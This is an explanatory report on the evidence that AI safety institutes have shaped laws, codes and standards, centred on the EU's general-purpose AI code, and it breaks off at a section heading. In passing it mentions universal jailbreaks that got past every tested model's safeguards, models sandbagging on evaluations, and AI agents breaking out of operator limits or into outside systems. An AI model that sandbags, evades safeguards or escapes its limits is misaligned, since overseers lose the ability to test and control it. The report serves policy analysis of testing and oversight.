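# How far AI safety institutes have influenced laws, standards and codes of practice: the evidence

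## What the institutes are, and what would count as influence

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests, studies or writes guidance on advanced AI, which in practice means whichever general-purpose models are currently the most capable. Most institutes have no regulatory powers, so they cannot make rules, fine a company or stop a release. Their founders still expected them to influence policy. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's founding paper, argued that governments would write effective rules for AI only once they understood the technology better, and promised that the institute's research would inform policy in Britain and abroad.

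### Founding and renaming

The British government acted first, announcing a taskforce on large AI models in April 2023 and turning it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute the same month and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an older agency that writes technical standards and guidance. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that focus on safety and have no regulatory powers. It counts seven jurisdictions with similar bodies by October 2024, the other four being Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists South Korea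 among later institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* reports that Australia's institute signed a cooperation agreement with the British one in May 2026. Many of these bodies work together in a network formed in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The EU's AI Office evaluates models and represents the EU at meetings of AI safety institutes, but it also enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. It is therefore better classed as a rule-maker than as an institute for the question of influence.

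On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government presented this as a sharper focus on crime and national security and removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's scope, though Kyle said its work would not change. The institute began in the science department, but its current government web page places it in the Cabinet Office.

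In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025 and kept it inside NIST. By mid-October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The latest change probably follows from a late-September executive order, described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, that directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". American documents therefore use three names for the office, and a search for only one will miss some of them.

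### What they may do

Testing is the institutes' core work. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. It often includes red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail or misbehave. The British founders named four areas for early tests: help with crime or weapons, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Lutnick gave the US institute a narrower list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), telling it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

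Companies give testers access to their models under voluntary agreements, which can lapse. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes an episode in autumn 2026 when the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The UK institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

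The institutes also publish research and write guidance. The US institute's research partnerships recently produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI built it with the institute and ran it on about 30 models, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The nearest example of guidance is a list of ten voluntary practices, dated 16 October 2026, which the US institute wrote with two security agencies. It covers incidents in which AI agents break out of the limits their operators set during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists steps such as restricting an agent's network access and preparing a shutdown policy.

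Publication matters for tracing influence, since a drafter outside government can hardly borrow from an unreleased report. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a US institute that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It also reported, citing two former officials, that the institute's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Such an institute might gain influence inside government while leaving less evidence of it.

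The British institute's founders wrote that it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." They added that it would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Lutnick gave the US institute the task of guarding American technology abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Influence can therefore include reducing regulation, for example if an institute persuaded a foreign government to drop a clause.

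### Where institute work could end up

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and regulators or courts can enforce it. Changing it takes another act of the legislature, so ideas written into a statute tend to stay there. Statutes also leave a comparatively good record of drafts, amendments and hearings, which makes it easier to see when a phrase was added and who proposed it.

A code of practice spells out how to meet duties that a law states in general terms. Firms can usually decline to sign, but declining may put them at a disadvantage. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Araujo and colleagues, who wrote while that code was still in preparation, expected developers outside it to have to prove compliance by other, more burdensome means.

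Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European committees CEN and CENELEC, where experts agree on common definitions, methods and requirements. Standards are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or a law requires them. The strongest European form is the harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, firms that meet it are presumed to comply with the law it supports. The AI Act provides for codes of practice and harmonised standards separately, and different people draft them, although Araujo and colleagues treat them as parts of one process.

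A procurement rule sets what officials may buy and on what terms. It applies to a supplier only if the supplier wants the contract, though to a company that sells to many ministries it can feel much like a legal duty. Governments can often issue such a rule without new legislation, and withdraw it just as easily. An institute's testing guide could be added to purchasing conditions within months and removed after the next election.

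### A ladder of evidence

An institute document might lead to anything from praise in a speech to a clause in a law. The table lists the kinds of evidence of influence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What there is to find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An institute, minister or third party says that institute work shaped a policy, and no document shows it | Whether the work had any effect |
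| Mention | A policy text names an institute or its work but takes no content from it | Whether the drafters used the work |
| Mandate | A law or order gives an institute a task | Whether the results reached any later rule |
| Matching text | A rule resembles earlier institute work in wording or structure | Whether both drew on something older |
| Matching text with a drafter's citation | The people who wrote the rule also name the institute's document as a source | Whether they would have written much the same clause without it |
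| Changed decision | Records show officials leaving one course for another because of institute work | How much other pressures contributed |

Documented uptake means that a policy text or its drafting record shows that someone used an institute's work. This normally requires a citation by the drafter, though a long and distinctive passage repeated word for word could qualify without one. Claimed influence is the weakest category. For example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ended its announcement of the Australian agreement by saying that AISI's research "continues to inform UK policymaking". This may well be true, but readers can't check it because the department named no policy.

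Mandates are easy to overrate, because they put the institute's name into an official text. In a mandate, influence runs from policy to the institute. The October 2026 practices on AI incidents show the direction. The White House had recommended work of this kind in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NIST presented the practices as progress on that recommendation, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The institute was carrying out policy. Uptake would begin if a legislature or a purchasing office then adopted the practices. (Legislators might also hand an institute a task because its earlier tests impressed them, but that would need evidence of its own.)

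Matching text has a different weakness. The institute and the rule-makers may both have drawn on a common source, meaning an earlier document or practice. The incident practices, for example, are partly based on NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents. If a state bill next year required AI developers to detect, respond to and recover from such incidents, its drafters could have taken that sequence from the institute or from the older guidance.

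The problem extends beyond one document. Safety evaluations grew rapidly in companies and a few nonprofit organisations in late 2022 and early 2023, according to Araujo and colleagues, before any institute existed. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests could be based directly on that practice. NIST also published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, about ten months before the US institute was announced. A statute that cites the framework is citing NIST's work, so crediting the institute would be a mistake.

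### What kind of use, and how strong a clue

Even a citation does not show how the person citing the research used it. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of evaluation, studied how officials use social research, and the literature that grew from her work usually separates three uses. In instrumental use, a finding changes a particular decision, as when a minister reads a test result and delays a contract. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how officials see a problem, perhaps over years, and its effect cannot be traced to any single decision. In symbolic use, officials cite research to support a position they already hold, or point to the existence of a study as proof that they have acted.

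The ladder detects instrumental use best and will miss much conceptual use. That matters because the British institute's founders gave it a largely conceptual mission, "to minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The ladder can also count symbolic use as real influence, because a citation added for show looks the same as one to a source that shaped the document. The documentary record is therefore weaker evidence for or against influence than it first appears.

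Process tracing is a method political scientists use to test causal claims about single cases. A clue supports the claim only if it would be unlikely without the supposed cause. An institute's own claim of influence is weak evidence by this test. The British institute's founders made its long-term funding depend on its showing a continued need for the money, so one would expect it to advertise its influence whether it had much or little.

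Bayes' rule puts the idea into numbers:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the institute's text caused the clause, divided by the probability of seeing it if the text did not.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before looking at the wording an investigator puts the odds that an institute's text caused a clause at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She then finds similar wording, which she judges twice as likely if the text caused the clause as if it didn't. This doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%, so the text still probably wasn't the cause. Next she finds a drafter's note that cites the institute's document, and judges such a note ten times as likely under influence as without it. This raises the odds to 5 to 1, or 83%.

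Most of the change in the odds comes from the citation. Its share would be even larger if the drafters would probably have copied the same phrase from an older document anyway, because similar wording would then have a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely change the odds.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the clues are independent of each other, both if the institute's text was the cause and if it was not. This may not be true in real drafting. A drafter might take a clause from a company's safety policy, then look for an official document with similar wording to cite in support. The resemblance and the citation would then appear together even though the institute had no influence. If the investigator allowed for this by lowering the citation's ratio to 4, the final odds would be 2 to 1, or 67%.

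## Three views of how much the institutes have shaped policy

People who follow the institutes disagree about how much these bodies have influenced policy. Optimists hold that the institutes supply technical evidence and methods that end up in rules. Sceptics reply that bodies with no powers have had little effect on binding law. A third view is that the institutes influence policy mainly indirectly, through the people they bring into government, the vocabulary they spread and the example they set. Most of the argument concerns Britain, whose institute is the oldest and among the best funded.

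### The optimists: evidence and methods that end up in rules

The optimists start from the premise that governments know too little about AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in its founding paper for the British institute that companies' own safety research met no common standard of quality, and that only governments could test for national security risks because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The resulting evidence, it said, would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". The AI Security Institute still lists among its aims "to shape global policymaking on this issue".

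Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, has argued for independent checks on companies. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in an interview that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain was "building scientific capability inside government" so that officials could understand AI systems as they evolve, "not after the fact", Computer Weekly reported.

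For example, the institute has measured how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. A rule-maker could in principle use a figure like this, for instance by requiring that a model's safeguards withstand expert attack for a set number of hours.

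Araujo and colleagues explain how a test might become a rule. They identify research, standards and cooperation as the three core functions of the early institutes, and they place evaluations at the centre of all three. Research produces a test that others can repeat. The test then serves as a benchmark for a standard procedure, and governments that share the procedure can compare results. Araujo and colleagues think evaluations suit this purpose because passing or failing one "should lead to predefined actions". This describes how tests ought to work, but someone with authority still has to define the actions.

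Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, examined the standards route in more detail. She considered institutes "well-placed" to contribute because they combine technical staff with government status, already work with one another across borders, and can bring together companies and researchers at home. If a law then referred to a standard that an institute had helped develop, the institute would have affected the law without helping to draft it.

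Fort compared three ways to organise the work:

- The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (the EU and ten countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan) could agree on standards among themselves through their institutes. She rated this high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, since most of the world would have no say. It might suit safety thresholds for the most capable models.
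- The United States and China could negotiate, with or without the other signatories. Fort expected medium speed and legitimacy, and thought incident response plans a good subject.
- Institutes could work through the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. This is the most legitimate route and also the slowest, as the committee typically revises standards every five years. Each country has one representative body, so an institute would have to advise that body or get one of its experts nominated to a working group.

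She hoped standards from the first group would spread to other countries. She called this "the AISI effect", after the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules influence practice outside the EU.

Fort's 2024 argument is about what institutes could do, so it is best read as a forecast and provides no evidence that they had this influence. She conceded that their engagement with standards had been "fairly limited so far", and that most of them, including the British one, would need a wider mandate and more staff to pursue the first option.

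Optimists generally don't see the institutes' lack of powers as a weakness. Araujo and colleagues think it has kept the institutes small and quick and spared them political fights over regulating a valuable industry. They also suggest that government status helps institutes negotiate access to models, because companies that refuse may face stricter enforcement later. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow law on the most advanced AI, but argues that the British institute should not become a regulator because regulatory duties would threaten its "status as a trusted, independent technical body". The institute would develop methods and another body would enforce them.

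### The sceptics: no powers, and politics decides

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research organisation and not one of the government institutes, makes the most developed sceptical case. Its *Safety first?* (2024), published six months after the Bletchley summit, cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the British government's institute the early access it had requested. Where companies did cooperate, testers could usually only send prompts to a model, without seeing its training data.

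The larger complaint was that no one had to act on a bad test result. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this with a system in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials and regulators could not refuse approval. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute." It wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute and other regulators powers to compel access and to stop unsafe products.

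It also doubted how much the tests could establish. A developer can change a model after the institute has tested it, and small changes may override its safety features. Results for a general model also reveal little about an application built on it, because the application's users and setting matter too. A key finding of *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's longer study of July 2024, was that evaluations are useful but cannot on their own determine whether a product is safe, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. If that is right, legislators have a reason to hesitate before basing a rule on evaluations.

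By 2026 the criticism had narrowed. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute credited the British institute with world-class technical capacity but still considered it reliant on voluntary cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action. Access to models had also improved since 2024. The Indian Express reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing that spring.

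The AI Security Institute's access to companies' models remains easy to lose. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute waited 17 days to regain access after the White House reportedly asked American companies to hold back new models in September 2026, though ministers have never confirmed a general loss of access. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes academics warning MPs of this danger two months earlier. Accounts of how deep the access goes also differ. The institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, whereas The Indian Express reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained.

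Most of this concerns whether testing keeps the public safe, not whether it shapes policy. An adviser with no powers can still write text that a legislature adopts. To show that institutes with weak powers also have weak influence, sceptics must argue that ministers will act on findings only when it suits them politically, because nothing obliges a government to act on them.

There is some evidence that ministers have shaped the institute's research agenda, which is the reverse of the influence that optimists describe. In 2023 Sunak said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Fifteen months later a new government removed bias from the institute's scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared that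 this would leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

Ministers have also been slow to turn the institute's expertise into legal powers. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A year later Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro presents Narayan's speech as a response to incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. If so, public accidents may have influenced the government more than laboratory results did.

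Some sceptics go further and worry that an institute can delay regulation. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie disputes the argument that Britain needs no further protection because it already has the institute. He says that it "has no power to compel companies to engage with it" and cannot respond if it finds a serious risk. If ministers accept the argument he disputes and pass no law as a result, the institute will have had a large effect on policy.

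Britain's lack of a statute is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it may seem, because it could mean either that the institute persuaded no one or that it persuaded officials whose ministers then had other priorities. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the country has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI, so there has been no British act that could have included the institute's methods. Rules in places that did legislate are a better test of the institutes' influence.

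### The indirect view: people, vocabulary and example

No single author makes the full case for the indirect view. Different writers each make part of it, and some also share the sceptics' worries about the institutes' powers.

The clearest evidence concerns the people the institutes employ. When The Indian Express profiled the British institute in May 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and an adviser on AI to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Adam Beaumont, its interim director, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Araujo and colleagues note that the American and British institutes recruited some of the field's most influential researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bringing technical talent into government among the British institute's main achievements,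 given that it pays less than the private sector.

Someone in Leung's position can explain a test result to a prime minister before any official has drafted a rule. Such advice might matter a great deal and leave no public record. It is hard to say how much this influence depends on the institute, because governments can hire technical people in other ways. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, has its own programme on AI safety.

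Araujo and colleagues write that evaluations create "a shared language for decision-makers on AI safety". Software can also spread such a language. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free tool for building and running model evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Agencies that use the same tool can more easily repeat each other's tests and compare the scores, and they may then write similar guidance without copying each other. The institutes can claim to have spread this language, though evaluations existed before they did.

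The institutes' most visible influence has been as an example to other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Olivia Shen, director of a technology programme at the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre, told The Indian Express that the British institute had become a template. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own body the following year. ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation* says Australia copied Britain's voluntary model. The Indian Express reported that by May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that resembled the British approach in some respects. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from that September, said Britain had already built the watchdog that American technology leaders were asking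 for.

The Australian case is suggestive, but the visit may not have been decisive. Australia had signed the Seoul Declaration in 2024, and Fort already counted it among the countries whose institutes might set standards together. Australia also copied a type of organisation and its voluntary arrangements, which a government can do without imposing any duties on developers.

A more general weakness of the indirect view is that it is difficult to prove wrong, because almost any policy can be credited to conversations that nobody wrote down. The view is useful only if its supporters say what they would expect to find in the record and what would count against the view.

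### Where the views part

The most direct disagreement is over whether institute text or methods reappear in rules. The optimists' case would be stronger if drafters cited institute guidance or a rule copied an institute's detailed test procedure. On Fort's route, a method enters a technical standard before it reaches a law. The institute's name may be lost along the way, so the search has to cover the standard as well. Rules on dangerous capabilities that cited only company policies or older work would support the sceptics. Former institute staff among the drafters, or a regulator that runs its checks with the institute's software, would support the indirect view.

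Test findings might also change officials' decisions without changing the rules. To show this, optimists need dated records of officials receiving a result and then altering a course they had already chosen. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, said of developers that "they actually strengthen their system with us", but that is influence over a product rather than over policy. Sceptics would expect releases to go ahead after worrying results, and governments to act only once an accident became public. Supporters of the indirect view would look for officials who describe a gradual change in how they understood AI, preferably in minutes or letters written before anyone asked them to defend the institute's budget.

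The hardest thing to establish is whether a rule would have been the same without the institute, because nobody can observe the alternative. Comparing successive drafts partly makes up for this. If a clause changes soon after an institute comments, and in the direction it recommended, that supports the optimists. Sceptics can point to clauses that predate the institutes, and the EU had begun designing its AI legislation by 2021, two years before the first institute existed. The indirect view would be more convincing if governments that hired institute staff or used institute tools wrote noticeably different rules from similar governments that did neither.

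It also matters whether laws draw on institutes' work or merely create institutes. A statute that requires a regulator to apply an institute's tests, or to update its thresholds from the institute's findings, would be strong evidence for the optimists. A statute that only founds, funds or renames an institute fits the sceptics' account, in which politicians shape the institute. It could still support the indirect view if the debates show that legislators modelled the new body on a foreign one, so the legislative record is relevant as well as the text of the act.

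## Did institute testing practice shape the EU code for general-purpose AI?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a good place to look for institute influence because the law required its drafters to consider international practice, and they wrote at length about model testing and published three drafts before the final version. The record contains less evidence of that influence than one might expect. The final safety chapter mentions the institutes once, as an example of a source that the EU's AI Office could endorse. Its testing requirements resemble the British institute's practice, but they also resemble older work by companies and researchers. The stronger evidence is that two of the code's vice-chairs had helped to build the British institute.

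### How the code came about

The AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code adds the kind of detail that Article 55 leaves out, such as how long a test should last and what testers should be able to see.

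Article 56(1) requires the AI Office to encourage such codes while taking "international approaches" into account. The Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs, for their expertise and independence, to lead four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. It gave them organisational support and legal advice but did not write the text itself.

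Work on the code began in October 2024. In November, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) set out general principles, some proposed measures and many open questions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December with far more detail, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March. The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops for developers and met representatives of member states and the European Parliament.

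The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing rules and applies only to models with systemic risk.

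### Where the texts name the institutes

The phrase "international approaches" in Article 56(1) is very broad. The chairs made it more specific in the first draft, listing "standards or metrics developed by AI Safety Institutes, or standard-setting organisations" among such approaches. They kept this wording in the drafting principles of the next two drafts.

| Text | Reference to institutes | What became of it |
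|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Institute standards and metrics count as an international approach; the chairs also want institutes' input on later drafts | The principle stayed through March 2025 |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same principle; the institutes' network might help developers share testing tools; government bodies may serve as outside assessors | The final chapter mentions neither role |
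| Third draft, March 2025 | The same principle, in the opening part | The final chapter does not include it |
| Final chapter, July 2025 | The network is an example of a source on risks that the AI Office may endorse | It has effect only if the Office endorses it |

The drafting principle shows that the chairs regarded institute work as a legitimate input, but not which work they read. There was little to read in November 2024, and Fort had recently described the institutes' engagement with standards as fairly limited. The chairs may have been allowing for standards they expected later. Their request for input is also weak evidence of influence, since an institute could have ignored it.

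The December draft came closest to giving institutes a role. The chairs wanted developers to share good testing methods and tools with one another, and suggested that the AI Office could arrange this, or a public body it designated, such as the international network of institutes. They also allowed government bodies to carry out the outside assessments that some models would need, and said this would make it possible for governments to recognise one another's results. An assessor did not have to be resident in the EU, so the British institute could have qualified.

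The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires outside evaluators to be qualified and independent of the developer, and does not mention government bodies. An institute could still meet these conditions, but the chapter no longer explicitly invites institutes to take part.

The one remaining reference is in Measure 2.1, on identifying risks. A company that signs the code must first list the risks its model might pose, taking into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, or other initiatives "endorsed for this purpose by the AI Office". The code gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, as its example of such an initiative.

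Under this clause, an institute's finding could influence a company's list of risks only if the AI Office endorsed the network and the network published or sent relevant information. The company would then have to consider that information, but it could still conclude after analysis that the risk did not apply to its model. The clause covers only the identification of risks and gives the network no say over how companies run their tests. Every company's list includes four risks regardless of what the network reports: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

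The Commission's main page on the code mentions no endorsement under Measure 2.1. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the AI Office could announce one elsewhere or tell the signatories directly. Endorsing the network would also be slightly odd, since the AI Office represents the EU at meetings of the institutes.

In the terms used earlier, then, Measure 2.1 is a mention, though it could become a working channel.

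### A source that left a clearer trace

For comparison, the code uses a report by RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) is about protecting the numbers that a model learns in training, since anyone who steals them can run the model. It describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last.

In November 2024 the code's chairs left open which security standards developers should meet. A month later they chose RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. They encouraged companies to aim for the fourth level or above if they expected states to try to steal their models.

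The final version of the chapter no longer requires a particular RAND level. Each company sets its own security goal, which must cover outside attackers, insiders and any other threats it expects. But the glossary describes the outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This closely follows RAND's description of a third-level attacker, with euros in place of dollars. Measure 7.3 also requires companies to report how far their protections align with international standards or other guidance, and gives the RAND report as an example. Companies can use the report this way without the AI Office endorsing it.

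The drafters cited RAND by name, took a benchmark from it and kept much of the substance after dropping the benchmark. The optimists would hope to find this kind of documented uptake for an institute. The citation also shows that the chairs were willing to credit an outside body when they wanted something specific from it.

One should be careful about reading too much into missing citations in the final text, however, because the drafters removed many references while keeping the rules attached to them. In December they required companies to encrypt stored model weights with at least 256-bit security, in line with a named NIST security standard. The encryption rule survives in the final chapter and the reference to NIST has gone. The December draft is therefore the fairer test, since the chairs cited sources freely in it. Its measures on model evaluation cite no institute publication. (The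 NIST references would not have counted for the US institute anyway, since those standards are older than it.)

### The testing requirements, one by one

Appendix 3 of the final chapter has the detailed rules for model evaluations. Four of its parts overlap most with what institutes do.

**Elicitation (Appendix 3.2).** Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capabilities. A tester who uses poor prompts or gives the model no tools may conclude that it is harmless when a more skilful user could do damage with it. In the first draft, the chairs asked for "best-in-class" elicitation and listed methods such as fine-tuning (training the model further for a task). In December they added that testers should match the skills of realistic attackers and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They also proposed that, for the most severe risks, companies put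 about as much effort into elicitation as into their leading research projects outside safety, with a suggested target of 75% of the engineering hours of the largest such project.

The final version keeps the comparison with attackers and the concern about sandbagging. Under it, testers should also reproduce the setting in which people will use the model, including its tools. The final version drops the comparison with other research projects and its numerical target.

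The British and American institutes both worked on this problem before November 2024, and the US institute's draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, addressed similar issues that July. But METR, an American nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, had published guidelines for capability elicitation in March 2024. A drafter could have written much the same clause without reading any institute document, so the resemblance is very weak evidence that an institute was the source.

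Under Appendix 3.3, companies must test whether their safeguards work as planned, including when someone tries to break them. They must also consider how far people have already got round the safeguards, and how likely the safeguards are to become more or less effective later.

The British institute's founders listed the strength of safeguards among its first subjects for testing. In February 2025, between the code's second draft and its final text, the institute published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, which proposed a five-step process that included a plan for reassessing safeguards after release. The paper might have helped the drafters sharpen a requirement they already had, but it can't have been the origin of that requirement. In November 2024 the chairs were already asking companies for a process to check whether their safeguards remained adequate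 as conditions changed, and for reports on how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 had also provided for assessing risk both before and after mitigations.

**Access, staff and time (Appendix 3.4).** The first draft promised evaluators enough time, access and computing power without giving figures. Under the July 2025 version, evaluators should have, as appropriate, access to a model's internal activations, its gradients (which show how its output responds to small changes), its raw outputs, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also receive relevant information about training data. The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most tests, rather than a fixed minimum, and cites no source for it.

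The code's access rules were probably not modelled on institute practice, because the limited access that the Ada Lovelace Institute described in 2024 fell well short of what the code now requires. The British testers' difficulties may still have persuaded someone that stronger rules were necessary. The rules are closer to the academic paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to see inside a model to find some of its faults. In the December draft, the chairs asked companies to work towards "grey- and white-box access", terms the paper also uses. Both are common in security testing, so the wording alone does not prove that the chairs took them from the paper.

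Appendix 3.5 of the code requires companies to have independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release, with two exceptions. The first covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already accepted as a reference. The second covers companies that search early but cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. These companies must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

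The December version contained a stronger hint of institute thinking. The chairs wanted outside assessment where a company lacked the expertise or information to do its own, and gave the example of a test that required sensitive national security information. In 2023 the British institute's founders had made nearly the same argument for government testing of AI. The final text omits the condition about outside assessment, though a trace of the idea remains in the chapter's list of test methods, which includes "proxy evaluations for classified materials", meaning tests that stand in for ones using secret information. But companies had their own reason to want such tests, because they could not publish or widely share dangerous weapons knowledge either.

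The general idea of outside testing also predates the institutes. The G7 countries called for independent external testing in their code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, shortly before the British institute opened. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to consider results from outside evaluators and governments. The chairs named both documents among their international sources in the conclusion to the first draft of the EU code.

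| Provision | What companies must do | Earlier institute work | Earlier common source | Evidence for institute influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (3.2) | Match the skills of likely attackers and the expected setting; limit sandbagging | NIST AI 800-1, draft of July 2024 | METR guidelines, March 2024 | Resemblance, with a common source likely |
| Safeguards (3.3) | Test under attack; consider whether effectiveness will change | British founding paper, 2023; British principles, February 2025 | OpenAI framework, December 2023 | Resemblance; the main idea was in the code's first draft |
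| Access and time (3.4) | Give deep access and adequate resources; 20 business days suits most tests | British testing, though with less access in 2024 | Casper and colleagues, 2024 | Weak; the chapter cites no source for the 20 days |
| Outside evaluators (3.5) | Use independent evaluators unless an exception applies | British argument for government testing, 2023 | G7 code, 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 | Resemblance; the drafters named the common sources |

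None of the four provisions has both matching text and a drafter's citation. Another provision has both. In December the chairs asked companies to disclose whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in decisions to release a model, and they cited the Seoul commitments as the precedent. The requirement remains in the final chapter. The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit, so this is documented influence by summit diplomacy, and it would be a stretch to attribute it to the British institute's testers.

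### The people who wrote it

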